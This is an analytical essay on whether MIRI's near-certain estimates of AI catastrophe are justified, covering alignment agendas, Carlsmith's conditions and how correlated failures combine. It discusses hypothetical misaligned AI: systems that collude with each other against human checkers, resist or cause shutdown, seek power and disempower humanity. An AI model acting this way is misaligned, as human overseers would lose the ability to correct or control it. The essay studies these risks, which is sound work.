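Soares supports more interpretability work. He thinks that to solve the central problem, the tools would have to keep working after the sharp left turn and give people a deep enough understanding to redirect the AI, and the AI's design would have to allow such redirection. He doubts that any of these conditions will be met. Christiano agrees that the problem is hard but thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic given how little he knows about the current state of the field.

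Steve Omohundro, the one named participant besides Yudkowsky in the MIRI discussion, proposed mathematical proof instead. Proofs may be hard to find, but checking them takes little computation. He mentioned a 500-line program that rapidly checks a library of 38,000 theorems. He wanted hardware that would not run an AI without a proof that it will stay within safe limits. For example, the makers of a robot butler might prove that it will never leave the house.

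Yudkowsky asked what such a theorem would prove about a modern AI. Engineers can prove how large the rounding errors in a network's arithmetic will be, but he doesn't expect rounding errors to kill anyone. He doesn't see how to get from facts about the numbers to facts about what a mind is trying to do in the outside world. Omohundro replied that engineers already represent things like a robot's position formally, and he hoped AI would move away from its present "sloppy" methods. His proposal looks promising for requirements about the butler's location, but much less so for a requirement such as "do not manipulate anyone", which nobody knows how to state in mathematics. Omohundro admitted that he wasn't yet sure how to constrain an AI's use of language.

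### Using many AIs instead of one

Eric Drexler suggests dividing the work among many narrow AI services, none of which has long-term goals. Soares expects either that the services will be too weak to matter or that one of them will contain an AGI, which would leave the whole alignment problem unsolved. He also expects other developers to build general systems and end the world before people using narrow services can prevent it.

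Other researchers want to have capable AIs check one another, for example in debates before a human judge. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs would be able to predict each other's behaviour from their code and make reliable agreements. An AI that wanted only paperclips and one that wanted only staples could both do better by dividing the world between them than by leaving it to people. Humans couldn't join the agreement, because they can't reason reliably about such code.

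Christiano considers this the wrong way to think about checks between AIs, because developers can keep training until they find an AI that raises convincing objections to another's proposals. They don't have to rely on what the AIs would gain by cooperating. This seems right as long as people can tell a good objection from a bad one. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for AIs far beyond human understanding, because people lose that ability.

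### Having AI do the alignment research

If people can't solve alignment in time, AI might. OpenAI adopted a plan like this, in which AI systems take over more and more of the alignment research. Yudkowsky objects that an AI able to find solutions the best human researchers cannot would already be dangerous. He makes the same objection to weak pivotal acts.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a weak version of OpenAI's plan from a strong one. In the weak version, AIs help people understand what is going on inside other AIs. They think this might be possible but argue that seeing a problem does not fix it. In the strong version, an AI works out how to align a superintelligence. They argue that people would have to trust that AI before anyone knew how to make it trustworthy. They also criticise Elon Musk's plan to build an AI that cares about the truth and would therefore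 keep humanity around because people are interesting. They argue that nobody knows how to give an AI that goal, and that an AI that had it would not need to keep people alive and happy.

*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* objects instead that a research assistant able to speed up alignment would also speed up AGI development. Since an aligned AGI is probably much harder to build than an unaligned one, it would be surprising if the assistant helped alignment more. Suppose that at today's pace alignment needs another 30 years and AGI needs 10. If AI doubles the speed of both, they need 15 years and 5, and alignment still comes 10 years after AGI. For alignment to be ready in time, AI would have to speed it up at least three times as much as it speeds up AGI.

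Christiano expects AIs to suggest ideas, spot problems and propose changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he thinks, they will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He concedes that this doesn't solve the problem. His argument weakens the case that AI will improve itself while alignment research stands still, but if alignment is as far behind as MIRI believes, helping both kinds of research equally isn't enough. Developers would have to direct most of the help to alignment or delay AGI while alignment research caught up.

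### The agendas Soares thinks attack the right problem

Soares was more positive about Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Wentworth suspects that very different minds will divide the world into many of the same concepts because of objective facts about the world. If so, people might learn to recognise concepts inside an AGI and choose which it should pursue. Soares doubts the hypothesis but says success would solve a big part of the problem. He also thought Wentworth had mostly stopped working on it. Wentworth corrected him, saying that he was studying how minds represent such concepts and hoped for theorems that would also cover new kinds of AI.

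Soares also approves of the aims of agent foundations, including the work by Kosoy and Garrabrant that MIRI supports. At the last decade's rate of progress, he expects this research to take a century to produce enough understanding. He wondered whether fifty researchers, rather than three to six, might find a shortcut.

In a footnote, he sorted the approaches into three rough groups. By his count, about three approaches supported by MIRI tried to attack the central problem, as did natural abstractions and perhaps very ambitious interpretability. About two more might make AI slightly safer if somebody else solved that problem. He judged that at least nine assumed the problem away or hoped to avoid it. These included political cooperation between AI developers, which he doubted could be achieved and thought would not remove the need for a technical solution.

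Soares concluded that alignment is "normally hard" and that very few people are working on the part that matters. He said that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated agendas, each of which would solve the central problem if it succeeded, he would start to think the odds might be in humanity's favour, even if he doubted every agenda. Yudkowsky has less faith in a larger field. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that a billion dollars would mostly produce noise, because the field can't recognise real progress. When a participant in the 2021 discussion argued that people solve big problems by solving many small ones, Yudkowsky replied that they probably disagreed about how much time remained and how hard alignment was.

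### The reasons side by side

The table gives the main reason Yudkowsky or Soares offered against each agenda. A reason is an instance of the central argument if it depends on having only one dangerous attempt, on safety failing to carry over from weak AIs to strong ones, or on the deadline. It is specific to the agenda if it would still apply without any of these.

| Agenda | Main reason for expecting failure | Kind |
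|---|---|---|
| An AI that wants exactly what people want | Too complicated to teach on the first try | Central argument |
| Corrigibility by formula | Known formulas give the AI a reason to prevent or cause shutdown, or no reason to keep the button working | Peculiar |
| Corrigibility by training | Obedience learned in training breaks in a more capable AI | Central argument |
| Training on human feedback | Good behaviour in safe training does not carry over to dangerous situations | Central argument |
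| Truthful AI | Truthfulness does not survive the sharp left turn | Central argument |
| Concept extrapolation | Work on simple classifiers does not carry over to AGI | Central argument |
| Distillation and amplification | No set of details makes every step work, and the copies are unfaithful | Peculiar |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | The reporter stops working when abilities suddenly grow | Central argument |
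| Interpretability | The tools will not be good enough in time | Central argument |
| Mathematical proof | What people can prove is not what they need to know | Peculiar |
| Narrow AI services | Too weak to stop others from building AGI | Central argument |
| AIs that check one another | The AIs cooperate with each other against people | Peculiar |
| AI that does alignment research | An AI able to do it is already dangerous | Central argument |
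| Natural abstractions | The main hypothesis is probably false | Peculiar |
| Agent foundations | Progress is about a century too slow | Central argument |

Ten of the fifteen reasons are instances of the central argument, and the other five are specific to their agendas. One of those five could instead be counted as an instance of the central argument, because Yudkowsky expects AIs to cooperate in this way only once they are very capable, so checks that worked on weaker AIs would stop working. Several agendas in the larger group also have problems of their own, such as systematic errors by human raters.

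## Whether the estimate rests on many failures or one

Most of Yudkowsky and Soares's objections to particular research agendas were instances of the central argument. This affects how high their estimates can reasonably be, because ten failures are much less likely to happen together if they have separate causes than if they share one.

### Conjunctive and disjunctive claims

An outcome is conjunctive if it needs every one of several conditions to hold. If survival needs A, B and C, then

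P(survival) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

An outcome is disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough to bring it about. If survival needs A, B and C, ruin needs only one of them to fail, so

P(ruin) = P(not A, or not B, or not C) = 1 − P(survival).

To call survival conjunctive is to say that several things must all go right, which is the same as calling ruin disjunctive, since any one failure is then enough to cause it. Similarly, a traveller with two connections arrives on time only if all three flights do, so one delay is enough to make her late.

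Research agendas combine the other way. If any one of them would solve alignment by itself, alignment fails only if they all fail:

P(all fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails given that the first did) × …

MIRI's leaders use lists of requirements for survival, which make ruin look more likely as they get longer, and lists of agendas, which have the opposite effect.

### Carlsmith's six conditions

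In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, drafted a report on the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. He assumed that a catastrophe would require six conditions to all hold, multiplied their probabilities, and got about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

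Soares thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he put his own rough numbers on the six conditions, each of which assumes that the earlier ones hold:

| Condition | Soares's probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost by 2070 | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth deploying | 90% |
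| Deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 95% |
| They go on to disempower humanity | 95% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 100% |
| All six | 69% |

Six conditions multiply to about 5% if their probabilities average about 61%, whereas Soares's probabilities average about 94%. A gap like this doesn't have to come from any single condition. Carlsmith thought he gave more weight than Soares to the hopeful answer on many questions, including how easy alignment is and how well society would respond. He was often quite unsure where Soares was more than 90% confident, and these differences added up.

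Carlsmith also had a shorter version with three conditions. Soares gave these 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. The difference between 77% and 69% came from dividing the same argument into fewer parts, not from anything new he had learned about AI. He considered both figures too low, partly because a catastrophe might happen without meeting all of Carlsmith's conditions. Most of his remaining hope lay in AGI taking longer than he expected. If developers could build such systems by 2070, his numbers imply about a 90% chance of catastrophe.

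Soares suspected that Carlsmith's result mostly reflected his method. People who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to choose probabilities near 50%. With *n* conditions, this pushes the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six conditions and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between them.

Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a disjunctive case for survival, in which any one of several lucky facts would save humanity, and this gave a 95% chance of survival. Soares replied that the restatement was no check on the original argument, because the habit of putting each probability near 50% pushes a disjunctive list of six towards 63 in 64. He wanted Carlsmith to also consider a *conjunctive* case for survival, in which several things must all go right. Survival might need at least 20 years of preparation (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research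 culture (60%). Those numbers, which Soares made up for illustration, give humanity a 22.5% chance.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. People might manage with less than 20 years, or an unimpressive research community might solve an easy problem. He also pointed out that some predictions are conjunctive, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. In those cases, the probabilities should be multiplied. His rule was to split an argument into premises that follow the subject's natural divisions. If one underlying factor would make several conditions true together, that factor should be its own premise.

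This rule applies to both optimists and pessimists. Soares is right that a forecaster can lower an estimate by adding steps, but he also has to show that his requirements for survival are necessary and explain how they depend on one another.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares had in mind an error that Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes the standard example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

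A low estimate in August 2015 may have been reasonable. Silver more likely underestimated Trump's chances of continuing to win after four successes, since a candidate who has won four stages is probably much stronger than he first appeared. Even people who know they should account for this find it hard to do so for successes they only imagine. They may also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Trump, for instance, won so many delegates that the last stage on Silver's list, a fight at the party convention, never took place.

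Yudkowsky goes too far when he concludes that nobody should estimate probabilities this way and calls it "a doomed methodology". He had cited a post by the blogger jefftk as an especially bad example, and jefftk responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). The post estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death could one day be revived. jefftk pointed out that each of his probabilities already assumed that everything earlier had gone right. He had given little weight to the possibility that a revived mind would be too expensive to run on a computer, because a world that got that far would very likely have cheap and powerful computers. He also saw no realistic route to revival missing from his list.

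Jefftk thinks that breaking a large question into steps usually helps. Businesses do this to estimate what share of a website's visitors will buy something, and he thinks it works much better than guessing the share directly. But a business can check each step against thousands of customers, and nobody has such records for superintelligence. His defence shows that the method can work when people apply it carefully, which Yudkowsky does not concede.

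Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, gives a different reason for taking low estimates seriously. When a forecaster multiplies conditional probabilities, one low number makes the result low. As an invented example, suppose each of six conditions independently has a 20% chance of turning out to be very unlikely. The chance that at least one does is about 74%, so the danger is probably small even if the average risk is considerable. This is a useful point about how risk may be distributed, but it doesn't lower the average. The same reasoning can also support pessimism, because if survival has six requirements, one hopeless requirement makes survival unlikely.

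### A five-stage estimate of 2.6%

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used the method in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He listed five things that might prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had not prevented it:

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% |
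| Better alignment methods work | 70% |
| People see the danger in time and shut the AI down | 60% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.026, or 2.6%.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought he had avoided it by making each probability conditional. He also noted that people often make the opposite mistake, forgetting to multiply when an argument needs several things to be true. Even a 90% chance of failure at every stage would make the overall risk only 59%.

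Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that Bentham's Bulldog had labeled his numbers conditional without treating them that way. The third row assumes ordinary training has already failed, yet Bentham's Bulldog still listed reinforcement learning among his reasons for hope there, so he counted some of the same evidence twice. Harms also thought the list missed other routes to disaster, such as someone misusing an aligned superintelligence or people gradually losing control because AIs outcompete them.

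Harms then broke the fourth row into five further requirements. The AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to join forces against it, they have to win, and they then have to keep the technology banned more or less permanently. At 80% each, a figure he took from Bentham's Bulldog's example, these multiply to about 33% instead of 60%. His reply has the same weakness he complains of, because people who have noticed the danger and joined forces against it are more likely to win. If each requirement has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the result is 59%.

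Harms would prefer only two stages, whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether it turns out fine if they do. He points out that a ban is what MIRI wants, so it makes little sense to count the chance of one against a book whose claim begins with "if". Leaving out the first and fourth rows gives

0.30 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.072, or 7.2%.

That is nearly three times as high, but still far below the 99% or so that Harms guesses Yudkowsky would give if somebody built a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment. Harms adds that Yudkowsky doesn't stand behind any such number. So the choice of stages explains only part of the disagreement, and most of the rest comes from the two 70% figures for alignment.

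Those two figures also depend on each other. If ordinary training fails because safety in weak systems doesn't carry over to strong ones, better methods may well fail for the same reason. Someone who therefore lowered the second figure from 70% to 20%, and changed nothing else, would raise their estimate of the overall risk from 7% to 19%.

### What Soares thinks survival requires

In July 2022, Soares argued that most possible futures contain ruin and that avoiding it requires many things to go right, which he sorted into three groups. He was responding to people who kept telling him that he seemed to treat catastrophe as a small target and to expect humanity to reach it through an elaborate balancing act.

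The first group concerns the state of the world. There has to be some way of using an early AGI, one weak enough for people to align, that stops anyone from destroying the world. A leading organisation has to know of such a plan and accept it. It also needs time to build, align and use an AGI, which probably requires either a lead of several years or rivals who are all cautious and friendly. Governments must also not interfere.

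The next requirements concern the technical solution. People working on alignment need a central part in designing the AGI and a productive approach, and they have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. They have to do much of this before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off using a misaligned one. The work also has to be possible to divide among many people, because there may not be time for a long series of steps that must be done in order.

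Soares's last group of conditions concerns how the organisations behave. The teams that build the first AGI must care about alignment in a sensible way, which excludes people who think raising the AGI with kindness is enough. Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and employees who see warning signs need enough influence to make others listen. The team must not leak the technology or split up and take it to rivals. Soares thinks that preserving the team's lead might give people three years to work on alignment instead of six months.

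He admits that some of these requirements can compensate for others. For instance, a very good technical solution might succeed even in a badly run organisation.

One reader, RAB, felt that Soares was teaching his view to newcomers instead of defending it against informed critics. RAB noted that Soares had left out some ways things could go well, such as a frightening accident followed by a huge effort, or AGI arriving later than MIRI expects. Bensinger answered that the post was mainly for people who already knew MIRI was pessimistic but couldn't see why Soares called ruin disjunctive. The post does explain that, but if explanation was its purpose, it can't also serve as the evidence for a risk above 90%. Soares names more than a dozen requirements and says little to show that each is necessary, or that people will probably fail to meet it.

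### Correlation through human competence

Soares himself raised the most obvious objection, that if Carlsmith can make catastrophe look unlikely by dividing it into steps, Soares can make survival look unlikely in the same way. Harms gives an extreme example of this reverse error. Someone who thinks humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in any given year, and compounds that figure over a century, ends up with a 63% chance of ruin.

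The result depends heavily on whether the requirements are independent. Suppose there are three, and each has a 30% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of survival is

0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

If the requirements are fully correlated, so that people meet either all of them or none, the chance of meeting them all is 30%. In an intermediate case, there might be a 25% chance that humanity is competent and meets each requirement with 90% probability, and a 75% chance that it isn't and meets each with 10% probability. Each requirement still has a 30% chance of being met overall.

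| How the requirements are related | Survival with 3 requirements | Survival with 10 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7% | 0.0006% |
| Partly correlated through competence | 18% | 9% |
| Fully correlated | 30% | 30% |

Soares accepts that his requirements are correlated, especially through competence, because people who can solve one of these problems are more likely to solve the others. He therefore says the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he lists. Strictly, this holds only if a competent humanity would be sure to meet every requirement. In the middle row of the table, a competent humanity sometimes fails, so a longer list still lowers the chance of survival, though much more slowly than if the requirements were independent.

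Correlation should therefore make Soares more hopeful than simple multiplication would. He remains pessimistic because he thinks humanity is very far from competent enough. His main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, during which, he says, the US government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. In his comments to Carlsmith, he called the pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning, yet he expected the world not to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He expected this even though only a few academics back that research, not the enormous businesses that back AI.

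Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but he pointed to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, much smaller disasters that people reacted to strongly. He added that some kinds of incompetence, such as an exaggerated fear of new technology, might even help. He thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, countries might ban the research and threaten to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might change people's minds, but he didn't expect one, because the AI would have to be strong enough to kill millions but too weak to kill everyone.

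The pandemic is good evidence that governments can waste a clear warning, but the nuclear accidents are evidence that they sometimes act on one. Neither shows how people would react to a machine that had openly tried to kill them. A few examples like these can justify serious doubt about humanity's competence, but hardly a confidence of more than 90%.

If a competent humanity would meet all of Soares's requirements and an incompetent one would meet none, the number of requirements would not matter. To put the risk of ruin above 90%, Soares would have to put the chance of a competent humanity below 10%. He more or less says this himself, since the one factor he knows of that could overturn his whole argument is whether humanity will rapidly become much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. He sees only a "teeny" chance that humanity will meet all the requirements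 without his being wrong about its competence or about the model as a whole.

### Agendas that fail together

Correlation between the items on a list makes survival more likely when every item is needed, and less likely when any one would be enough, as with research agendas.

Suppose there are ten agendas, each with a 10% chance of solving alignment. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fail is only

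0.90¹⁰ = 0.35, or 35%.

Someone who doubts each of these agendas should therefore still expect alignment to succeed. The chance that they all fail would be 99% only if each had about a 0.1% chance of success.

Now suppose there is a probability *c* that one obstacle defeats every agenda. If there is no such obstacle, each of the *n* agendas succeeds independently with probability *p*. Then

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × (1 − p)ⁿ.

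With *c* at 95%, *p* at 10% and ten agendas, this gives

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.967, or about 97%.

| Assumption about the ten agendas | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Independent, 10% each | 35% |
| Independent, 1% each | 90% |
| Independent, 0.1% each | 99% |
| 95% chance of a common obstacle, otherwise independent with 10% each | 97% |

Yudkowsky and Soares would have a very hard time reaching near-certainty by judging research agendas separately. They would need a reason to give each one a 0.1% chance of success instead of 1%, and nobody can predict the success of a new research programme that precisely. Someone who believes the agendas share a common obstacle doesn't need that precision, because they can expect an agenda to fail even if it looks promising in every other respect.

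This also explains why Soares isn't reassured by how different the existing agendas look. If there is a 95% chance that they share an obstacle, ninety more of the same kind would only lower the chance of total failure from 97% to 95%. If the hundred fairly unrelated agendas he wished for each had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would succeed. He would have no reason to want unrelated agendas if he thought the present ones were failing for unrelated reasons.

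But a common obstacle doesn't make near-certainty easy to justify. Suppose ten agendas would each have an independent 10% chance of success without the obstacle. For the chance that all ten fail to reach 99%, the probability of the obstacle has to be about 98.5%. The obstacle also combines three claims from the central argument: safety doesn't carry over to strong AIs, nobody gets a second chance, and no safer method is ready in time. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 86%. To raise that to 95%, each claim would need a chance of a little over 98%.

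At this point MIRI's leaders are defending a conjunctive argument for ruin, the kind whose probabilities Yudkowsky tells people not to multiply. They could reply that the parts support one another. Carlsmith looked for such connections and found some, including a fast increase in AI abilities and general incompetence. But he saw no obvious causal link between how easy alignment is and how soon AGI arrives or how well society responds. The best connection he found there was that "Eliezer is right about stuff". Someone with evidence that Yudkowsky was right about two of the three parts would have good reason to trust him on the third, but the connection doesn't help without that evidence.

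A commenter under Soares's exchange with Carlsmith had a similar difficulty. The commenter found it plausible that a powerful AI would end up with goals its makers didn't intend, but couldn't see how anyone could be more than 95% sure of this when nobody yet knew how to build such systems.

### Technical difficulty or human competence

Yudkowsky and Soares each trace most of the danger to a single source, but not the same one. Yudkowsky attributes nearly all of it to the first critical try and claims to know much less about politics. Bensinger's *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* reproduces a conversation in which Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky how he expected governments to respond to AI. Yudkowsky said he could offer only "weak defaults". He was sceptical that the United States and China would cooperate deeply before a disaster, but only because he doubts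 any prediction that politics will go better than it ever has.

Bensinger reasons the same way. He bases his high estimate on strong claims about AI and "quite weak claims about humanity/society". He thinks any adequate plan needs many unusual things to go right, so he can predict that civilisation won't carry one out even if he can't say exactly where it will go wrong.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI risk, instead thought MIRI's argument was almost more about sociology than computer science, since it assumes that people won't react in time, give up profits or coordinate. He thought this was a large part of why it seems overconfident, because few people believe sociology can make reliable predictions. Stefan Schubert, another critic, wanted Bensinger to answer the simple argument that nobody can be confident of ruin because it depends on how society will respond,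 which nobody knows.

Bensinger replied that he was uncertain whether people would panic and ban AI, but that a ban would change his estimate less than Schubert supposed. He thought it might delay superintelligence by 5 years, or at best 20. If superintelligence came in 2055 instead of 2035, he would still very much expect a catastrophe, because somebody would still have to solve alignment. This is a good answer to Schubert's argument as stated, because uncertainty about society's response matters only if some of the likely responses would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and Bensinger thinks hardly any would. But this reply depends on his prior confidence that alignment will remain unsolved after 20 more years of work.

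Soares's pessimism depends more on people and time. In his comments to Carlsmith, he said he expected alignment to be too hard to finish in the time between one team having a sufficiently capable AGI and somebody deploying a misaligned one, though he didn't expect it to be the hardest technical problem humanity had ever faced. He also said he would give much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

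These views are compatible, and Soares says he mostly agrees with *AGI Ruin*. Whether humanity survives depends on how hard alignment is compared with what people can achieve in the time they have. Yudkowsky and Bensinger are mainly confident that the task is very hard, while Soares is mainly confident that people are not capable of it. If governments and companies suddenly handled AI extremely well, Soares says he would have to abandon most of his confidence. Bensinger would also become more hopeful, but he would still be waiting for a technical breakthrough.

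Their near-certainty therefore rests much more on this one comparison than on a sum of separate failures. The failed agendas and unmet requirements support the comparison as examples, but each further example adds little. Successfully defending one agenda against an objection specific to it would hardly change the estimate. Evidence that safety carries over from weak AIs to dangerous ones, or that people respond well once they see the danger, would change it a great deal.

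## How much room the estimate leaves for being wrong

A person can follow MIRI's argument, find no mistake in it, and still have good reason not to be 99% sure of its conclusion. Suppose the argument implies a 99% chance of ruin if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Arguments that look sound sometimes contain a mistake, and nobody has been able to test this one on a real superintelligence. The person therefore has to combine two cases. If *t* is the person's trust in the argument and *b* is the chance of ruin if the argument is wrong, then

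P(ruin) = t × 0.99 + (1 − t) × b.

With 80% trust, an overall estimate of 95% requires

0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × b = 0.95, so b = 0.79.

The person must think ruin about 79% likely *even if the argument is wrong*. The requirement depends heavily on the amount of trust:

| Trust in the argument | Chance of ruin needed if it is wrong, for 90% overall | The same, for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 91% |
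| 80% | 54% | 79% |
| 90% | 9% | 59% |
| 95% | Any | 19% |

Being 80% confident in MIRI's argument is already a high level of confidence. In a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus names three questions that they leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. A reader who is 93% sure of MIRI's answer to each, given the others, is about 80% confident in the whole argument.

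A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, so *b* need not be small. Someone who would put the chance of ruin at 20% without MIRI's argument, and who gives the argument an 80% chance of being right, ends up at 83%. MIRI's leaders can defend a higher figure only if they trust their reasoning almost completely or have a separate reason to expect ruin if it fails. Yudkowsky offers such a reason.

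### Why Yudkowsky expects surprises to make things worse

Yudkowsky grants that he will be wrong about all sorts of things, because nobody has built an AGI before, but he doesn't find this comforting. He compares it to rocketry, where a first prototype built on a badly mistaken theory usually explodes even earlier than the engineers feared, in a way they didn't foresee, rather than flying exactly where they wanted on half the expected fuel. He expects AGI to be worse, because developers can't fully test it beforehand and because an intelligent system may be working against them.

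He discounts promising plans steeply, giving no chance to one that seems 40% likely to work, and this allows for problems nobody has thought of. He also doesn't expect people to decide much more carefully once they are frightened.

This is a strong argument against someone with a plan. A launch needs many parts of the engineers' theory to be right, so a mistake in any of them can destroy the rocket. But MIRI is predicting that the launch will fail, and a mistake in that prediction can be good news. If a sceptic expects an explosion because the fuel is unstable, and the fuel turns out to be stable, the rocket is safer than the sceptic thought, though it may still explode for another reason. If MIRI has answered Kraus's first two questions wrongly, alignment is easier than it thinks or a misaligned AI is less likely to win, and either would make survival more likely.

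Yudkowsky could answer that survival is such a small target that ruin remains likely even without any one of the reasons for expecting it. Harms adds, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, that people who expect humanity to stay in power haven't listed every way they could be wrong either. These points raise *b*. But MIRI's argument was meant to show, among other things, that the target is small, so someone who doubts the argument can't assume this. Experience with new machines is independent evidence that a first attempt will fail, but much weaker evidence that the failure will kill everyone.

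The discount also applies to the AI. An AI that tried to overthrow humanity would be doing something unprecedented, without a full rehearsal, against people who might act unexpectedly. A vastly superior planner could probably cope with this, but the first AI to make an attempt might not.

Yudkowsky also says that bad surprises outnumber good ones. Anyone as pessimistic as he is has to believe something like this. Take a person who puts ruin at 99%. Bad news could raise that to 99.9%, and good news might lower it to 50%. The average of the person's possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, should equal today's estimate, or the person ought to change it now. Good news must then have a chance of only about 1.8%:

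0.018 × 0.50 + 0.982 × 0.999 = 0.99.

Bad news would have to be more than fifty times as likely as good news. Experience with rockets may show that unpleasant surprises are more common than pleasant ones, but it would take a great deal of experience to show that they are more than fifty times as common.

Carlsmith has stated that nobody should think it more than 10% likely that their probability for something will later be ten times as high. He meant this chiefly as a warning to people who dismiss AI risk, but it also means that a person who gives humanity a 1% chance of survival should think it at most 10% likely that they will one day raise that estimate to 10%.

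### Preparing for luck that nobody can predict

Yudkowsky wants people to be ready for a positive model violation, a lucky surprise that he also calls a miracle. One example might be a discovery that ordinary training gives AIs a few simple goals that people can read and edit. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes him as writing in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

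Preparing for such luck means understanding the real difficulties, keeping some money and capable researchers available, and staying honest enough that others will cooperate when an opportunity comes.

Suppose there are 20 possible strokes of luck, each with a 0.25% chance, and at most one will happen. The chance that one of them happens is then 5%. A group that prepares for only one of them succeeds at most 0.25% of the time. A group with more general preparations might be able to use any of the 20, but succeed in only a third of the cases where one happens. Its chance of success is about 1.7%, nearly seven times as high.

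The advice is harder for one researcher to follow, because a researcher has to work on something specific. But a field can spread its people over many projects, and each person can work on a long shot without pretending it will probably succeed. Yudkowsky objects to the pretending, which he thinks usually produces harmful schemes that take resources from better work.

### Where Soares thinks survival could come from

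In his 2022 post as So8res, Soares said his remaining probability of survival comes from three possibilities. Humanity may turn out more competent than he expects, his whole model may be wrong, or people may meet every requirement on his list anyway.

Soares doesn't divide the probability among these possibilities, but he put ruin above 90%, so together they must come to less than 10%. If he gave his model a 30% chance of being badly wrong, the chance of survival in that case would have to be below one in three, even if he gave his other hopes zero probability. So he must either trust the model a great deal or, like Yudkowsky, think ruin is likely even if the model is wrong.

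He does have a reason to expect little from political surprises. After the 2012 US presidential election, he thought pressure was building among voters and hoped it would push both parties towards positions he liked. He says he was right about the pressure, but the 2016 election was not what he had hoped for. He concludes that shocks leave the world in an even stranger state rather than the one he would choose.

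This is the rocket argument applied to politics, and it has a similar weakness. A clumsy ban, passed after a shock and for confused reasons, might still keep people from building a superintelligence, even if it didn't produce the world Soares would choose.

Soares also thinks people are hopeful about whichever part of the problem they know least. Engineers can see the technical work is in a terrible state but imagine the policy experts have things under control, while the policy experts see the problems in policy and trust the engineers. If he is right, both groups are too optimistic overall. But specialists may be too gloomy about their own part, because they see its mistakes. Karnofsky believes most successful human projects look like "dumpster fires" to the people close to them.

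### Whether luck could be enough

Karnofsky's examples in *Success without dignity* include the eradication of smallpox and the lack of any nuclear detonation outside tests since 1945. He expects society to handle AI badly, with fallible safety methods, rules that companies can evade, and reckless people at even the best laboratories. He compares this to a bed net with gaping holes, which may still protect the person under it from malaria.

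He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even without very surprising discoveries. He finds it plausible that AIs of roughly human ability will be easy to align, but also that they will be extremely hard to align. In the easy case, an AI would learn from human writing what it means to do what a supervisor hopes for, and a little further training would be enough to make it act that way. Developers could improve their odds with methods they already know. For example, they could train some AIs to report dangerous behaviour in others, and have people investigate a random sample of the reports in depth.

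If this worked, safe AIs could greatly outnumber dangerous ones. The safe ones might then find an alignment method that also works on stronger systems, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments act. They might also get so good at fixing security holes that people could contain even very capable AIs.

Karnofsky considers three main objections. AIs may outgrow their supervisors too quickly, human-level ability may be very hard to get without dangerous ambitions, and a few misaligned AIs may be able to cause a catastrophe despite all the safe ones. He thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right. Say that each has a 40% chance, that they are independent, and that any of them would be fatal. The chance that none is right is

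0.60³ = 0.216, or about 22%.

So Karnofsky's case against near-certainty doesn't require much optimism, because a person can find every one of these objections unconvincing and still put the risk near 80%.

He goes too far, though, in saying that hope should be the starting point because an AI takeover is a fairly specific event. Soares starts from the opposite assumption, that survival is the narrow outcome. The same outcome sounds ordinary when described as "people stay in charge" and remarkable when described as "people stay in charge of machines that can outthink them", so its probability can't be inferred from either description.

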